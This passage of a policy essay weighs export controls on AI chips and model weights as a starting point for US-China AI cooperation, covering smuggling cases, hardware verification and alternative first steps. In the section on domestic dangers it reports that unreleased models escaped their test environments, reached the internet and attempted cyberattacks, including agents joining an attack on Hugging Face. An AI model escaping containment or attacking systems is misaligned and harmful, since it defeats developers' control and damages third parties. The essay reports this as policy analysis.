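If only the first four are true, export controls are worth having, but negotiators would still need a reason to begin with them.

### Would Beijing see a shared danger?

Chinese officials seem to fear advanced AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, warned that hostile users could turn AI against the country's critical infrastructure, and he singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). China appears to be acting on this fear. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that it is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting access to approved users.

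But fearing American models does not give China a reason to endorse American export controls, which mostly restrict China. In his September essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive asked for both China's cooperation and continued limits on its chip purchases. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

American licensing decisions have made the security case for export controls harder to believe, because a chip that is too dangerous to sell does not become safer when the government takes a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that chip makers could sell high-end chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) had already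 criticised an earlier deal, with a 15% share, for muddling security with trade.

If the American controls on China stay in place whether or not China signs, China would get most of the benefit without signing, because the United States has its own reasons to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. If China did sign, its developers, who win users abroad by publishing weights, would need a licence to publish them. China would also be supporting a practice that it criticises at the UN.

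The United States would therefore have to offer something that China could get only by signing. It could offer more chips, but Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they can already buy. Lutnick testified that China's policy was an obstacle to those sales, according to a May 2026 opinion article in The Washington Times. Access to American models for cyber defence would also be valuable, but the consultant Paul Triolo calls it "politically radioactive" in Washington.

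A rule that also restricts American companies would be a more realistic offer. Before the September summit, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules applied equally to its own companies. Under the illustrative text, American officials would have to refuse to license the weights of the most dangerous models even to a British bank. China could hardly call that refusal containment. If China does withhold the weights of its own best models, the rule would also restrict it less.

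The claim of shared danger is therefore fairly strong for the weights of models that can carry out severe attacks, but weak for chips, which every government wants more of.

### How long will there be few suppliers?

China has made little progress towards replacing American chips in quantity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei cannot get it abroad, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

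Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controlling chips no longer amounts to controlling AI. Developers can improve their algorithms, and smaller models are useful for many purposes. DeepSeek built a competitive model even though export controls had limited its supply of chips.

Developers may also need fewer chips in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. The leading models are much larger, and nobody knows whether the method will work for models that size. If it does, large training runs would be harder to find.

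Chip suppliers probably have until about 2030, and perhaps longer, to use their position. Model suppliers have far less time because strong open-weight models are already available to anyone.

### Does the law already exist?

The United States and its allies already license chip exports, but the law on models is much less settled. According to Holland & Knight, the American rule of November 2026 removed model weights from the US control list. The United States would therefore have to restore that control or write a new one before applying the illustrative clauses on weights. Asking China to license weights before then would be awkward.

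The law on renting out computing power is also unsettled, as WilmerHale noted of the November rule. BIS is accepting comments on that rule until 19 January 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so the details may still change.

Supporters can reply that setting up a licensing office is the slow part, and one already exists. BIS put model weights on the list in January 2025 without a new statute. But a different administration took them off in less than two years. A foreign government relying on the American control would have to consider that the next president might drop it too.

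### What smuggling shows about enforcement

In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order for 27 servers containing Nvidia H100 chips. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, an associate emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

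Exporting these servers to Malaysia did not require a licence, so no licensing officer examined the sale. The November rule closed that gap, but its exemption for buyers with American headquarters may be a weak point. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies owned by Chinese investors had leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Exporters do have to report sales made under the exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

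Inspectors can also be deceived. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that people connected with the server maker Super Micro allegedly sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a Bangkok company that sent them to China. They allegedly used a hair dryer to remove stickers from the real servers, then put the stickers on dummies for compliance officers to find. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer had far too little data-centre space. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans to grow are not a warning sign. Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

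The best estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the known allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated how many traders sell banned chips inside China and how many each sells, which gave 700,000.

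The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is 1.25 times what investigators have found if they find 80% of it, and ten times as much if they find 10%. For 2024, the CNAS (2025) estimate of about 140,000 chips is close to Epoch's 169,000, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model.

Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, also found diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

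Enforcement is active but slow. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre operator, in 2024, and its agents visited the company in June 2025. The statement disclosing the criminal investigation announced no charges.

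Whether this record is good enough depends on what the controls are for. If Epoch is right, smuggling increased China's computing power by about half. A government that wants to keep a lead could still count the controls as a partial success, since China would presumably have bought many more chips without them. But the smuggled chips would be enough for about 870 data centres at the capacity threshold in the November rule, so the controls have failed if the aim is to deny dangerous users even one such centre.

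China's participation could make the controls easier to enforce. Epoch notes that selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so American investigators get no help there. If the Chinese government agreed to the rules, it could prosecute the sellers, but it would have little reason to do so while the rules mainly kept chips out of China.

### What governments can verify now

Ansari's review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware found that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table lists some of the main methods.

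| What a government wants to know | Method | Readiness | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a site contain a large cluster? | Electricity use and heat images | Usable now | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Are the declared chips there? | Physical inspection | Usable now | It takes many inspectors and gives no continuous view |
| Where is a chip? | Timed replies to coded signals | Possible soon | A determined owner might build equipment to fake them |
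| Is a customer training a large model? | Cloud records and software that classifies the work | Usable now if the provider cooperates | A customer can split the work between providers |
| How much computing has a chip done? | A secure counter on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype exists |
| Is a developer's training record true? | Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | No secure and efficient method exists |

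Even methods that are usable now can produce many false alerts. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are large training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 training runs but also 495 other jobs, so about five in six alerts would be false. Inspectors would need another way to decide which alerts to pursue.

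An export agreement needs less verification than a treaty on training. To enforce conditions on a chip sale, a supplier mostly needs to know that the chips are at the agreed site, which inspections and timed replies from the chips could establish fairly cheaply. Ansari cites an estimate that a location network would cost less than $1 million over several years. Some importing countries may also help. Malaysia, for example, plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

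The methods for checking training may come too late, because chip supply may have become less concentrated by the time they are in common use. A secure counter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, the counter would be in common use between about 2032 and 2034.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, doubts that any promise from China could be checked. He said in September that the Cold War offered no model for AI because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He was discussing an agreement on how fast each country trains models, and his objection to that is strong, but it is only partly right about exports.

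A promise not to publish certain weights is easy to check, because a developer that publishes a model wants people to find it. Other governments could download the model and test it, though by then it would be too late to stop it from spreading. They could also test a hosted model by opening an account. But if China or the United States secretly gave weights to a friendly government, the other might never find out, and none of the methods in the table would help.

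For secret transfers, an agreement has to rely on each government's interest in keeping its promise. The Center for American Progress argues that talks with China require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. It is plausible that self-interest would prevent transfers to terrorists, whom both governments fear, but much less plausible that it would prevent transfers to allies.

### Dangers inside the developer's own country

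An export rule applies when something is transferred, so it does not stop a developer from building a dangerous model or using one in its own country. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) refers to recent incidents in which unreleased models inside American AI companies broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. METR's investigation of one case found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

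None of the clauses in the illustrative text would have prevented this, because the developer had not sold the models, published their weights or given foreign customers access. Yet agents that can attack a company in their own country could attack a Chinese hospital just as easily, so the harm can cross a border without any export.

Supporters of export controls could answer that most developers want foreign customers, so governments would learn about most of the leading models if each had to be tested before it was sold abroad. But a developer may have used its model for months before then, and a company that keeps its best model for itself might never submit it. Governments need domestic rules for that case, whether or not they agree on export controls.

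An export agreement might lead to a wider one by giving governments shared tests and officials who know each other. It might also let them announce that they had dealt with AI and stop there. Nuclear suppliers have kept their rules for decades, but the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals through separate talks.

There is little evidence from AI itself, but it is mildly encouraging. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Trump and Xi reached an understanding that extended the idea to other military decisions. A narrow understanding can evidently grow, but this one took two years to do so, remains vague and had nothing to do with exports.

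### Galileo and the wish for independence

Countries that depend on a supplier may decide to build a replacement, as Europe did with its satellite navigation system, Galileo. The United States let civilians everywhere use its Global Positioning System (GPS), but it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, and its military could still restrict the service after that. European governments did not want their transport networks to depend on American decisions about GPS, so they approved Galileo's development in 2002. Galileo began offering services in 2016.

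The United States restored the accuracy of the civilian GPS signal before Europe committed to Galileo, but Europe went ahead because the United States could degrade the signal again. Loosening the controls on chips may likewise not remove the motive they gave China to make its own. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, and that later permission to buy Nvidia's H20 chip did not fit Beijing's plans.

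Galileo is a closer parallel for hosted AI models than for chips, because Europe feared losing a service rather than being refused a product. The order that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that such a loss was possible. MacCarthy expects the United States will now find it hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models. Galileo took 14 years to go from approval to a working service, but a company can switch to an open-weight model in days.

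Some proposed controls would add to the problem. One proposal is for chips that stop working unless a supplier government renews permission to use them. Ansari considers this politically speculative because importing states would be unlikely to accept chips in their infrastructure that a foreign government could switch off.

Export controls can also provoke retaliation. In *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, Triolo points to China's countermeasures on critical minerals and recommends clearer definitions and thresholds that keep up with industry. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict controls speed up the growth of a rival's own industry, while very loose ones allow steady evasion.

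Wanting independence does not guarantee achieving it, as Huawei's small output shows. Suppliers could also make countries want it less by offering promises like the notice period in the illustrative text, though these would probably reassure Brazil or France more than China.

### Other ways to begin

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a dialogue in which neither side has to give anything up. Technical experts would compare how they test for and reduce the risks of cyberattack, weapons and serious failures. The two governments would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Each would then act on what it learned without waiting for the other.

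They also want each government to send both senior officials and technical experts. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical specialists while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

A dialogue without commitments is the better place to start if neither government is ready to accept limits, which seems to be the case now. It could also produce the test methods that an export threshold would need. But it gives neither government a way to object when the other ignores a danger that both have recognised, and it could continue for years without changing what any developer does.

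MacCarthy separately proposes reviewing models before release. A neutral body would set standards for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, and approved auditors would test every model against those standards. The United States could require websites that host foreign open-weight models to check that the models had passed. Pre-release review would be a better place to start than export controls for a government that mainly worries about the models people use within its borders, because it covers both domestic and imported models. It would not stop a developer from using an unreleased model internally.

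Chatham House prefers several layers of control. Governments would limit the computing power available for training, restrict who can send which requests to a model, and check who uses advanced systems through the cloud. If each layer independently stopped 70% of dangerous users, only 2.7% would get past all three. But the layers are not independent, because someone who runs an open-weight model on smuggled chips avoids the controls on both requests and cloud use.

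Layered controls suit allies that want to act without China, since they do not depend on one chokepoint. They are more a reason to extend export principles beyond chips than an alternative to those principles. But they need more coordination, because a customer refused in one country can look for a supplier in another with weaker controls.

Goldstein and Salib start with the pace of AI development. They argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should seek a mutual slowdown and be prepared to threaten China's trade to get it. If the main danger comes from building more capable models, they are right to start there, and export controls do not address most of the problem.

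Starting with export controls would work only if Washington accepted limits on American companies, both sides could check training, and the threat was believable. All three conditions are now doubtful. Trump opposes slowing AI development, and the methods for checking training are years away. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that China, which controls about 70% of the global supply of rare earths, restricted them in response to earlier trade pressure, while exporters found new routes around the tariffs.

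Governments could also begin by warning each other about incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that governments commit to contacting each other between scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. An opinion article in Townhall proposed that each president name one official to build such arrangements. Unlike an export rule, a duty to warn would cover an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory. It would also require no change to chip controls, so China would not have to endorse them.

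Incident notification is probably the best first step for the United States and China while they distrust each other and accidents keep happening. It cannot prevent the first accident, and it depends on each government learning what its own companies have done. If the more pressing danger is that someone will buy or download a model capable of a severe attack, export controls are a better place to start, because a warning after the transfer is of little use.

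Even then, the item to start with would depend on whether China was involved. The United States and its allies could begin with security and location checks on chips, because they control the supply and can use existing methods. With China, they would do better to begin with the weights of a narrow class of dangerous models. The United States would first have to put weights back on its own control list and show that it would deny those weights to its allies as well.
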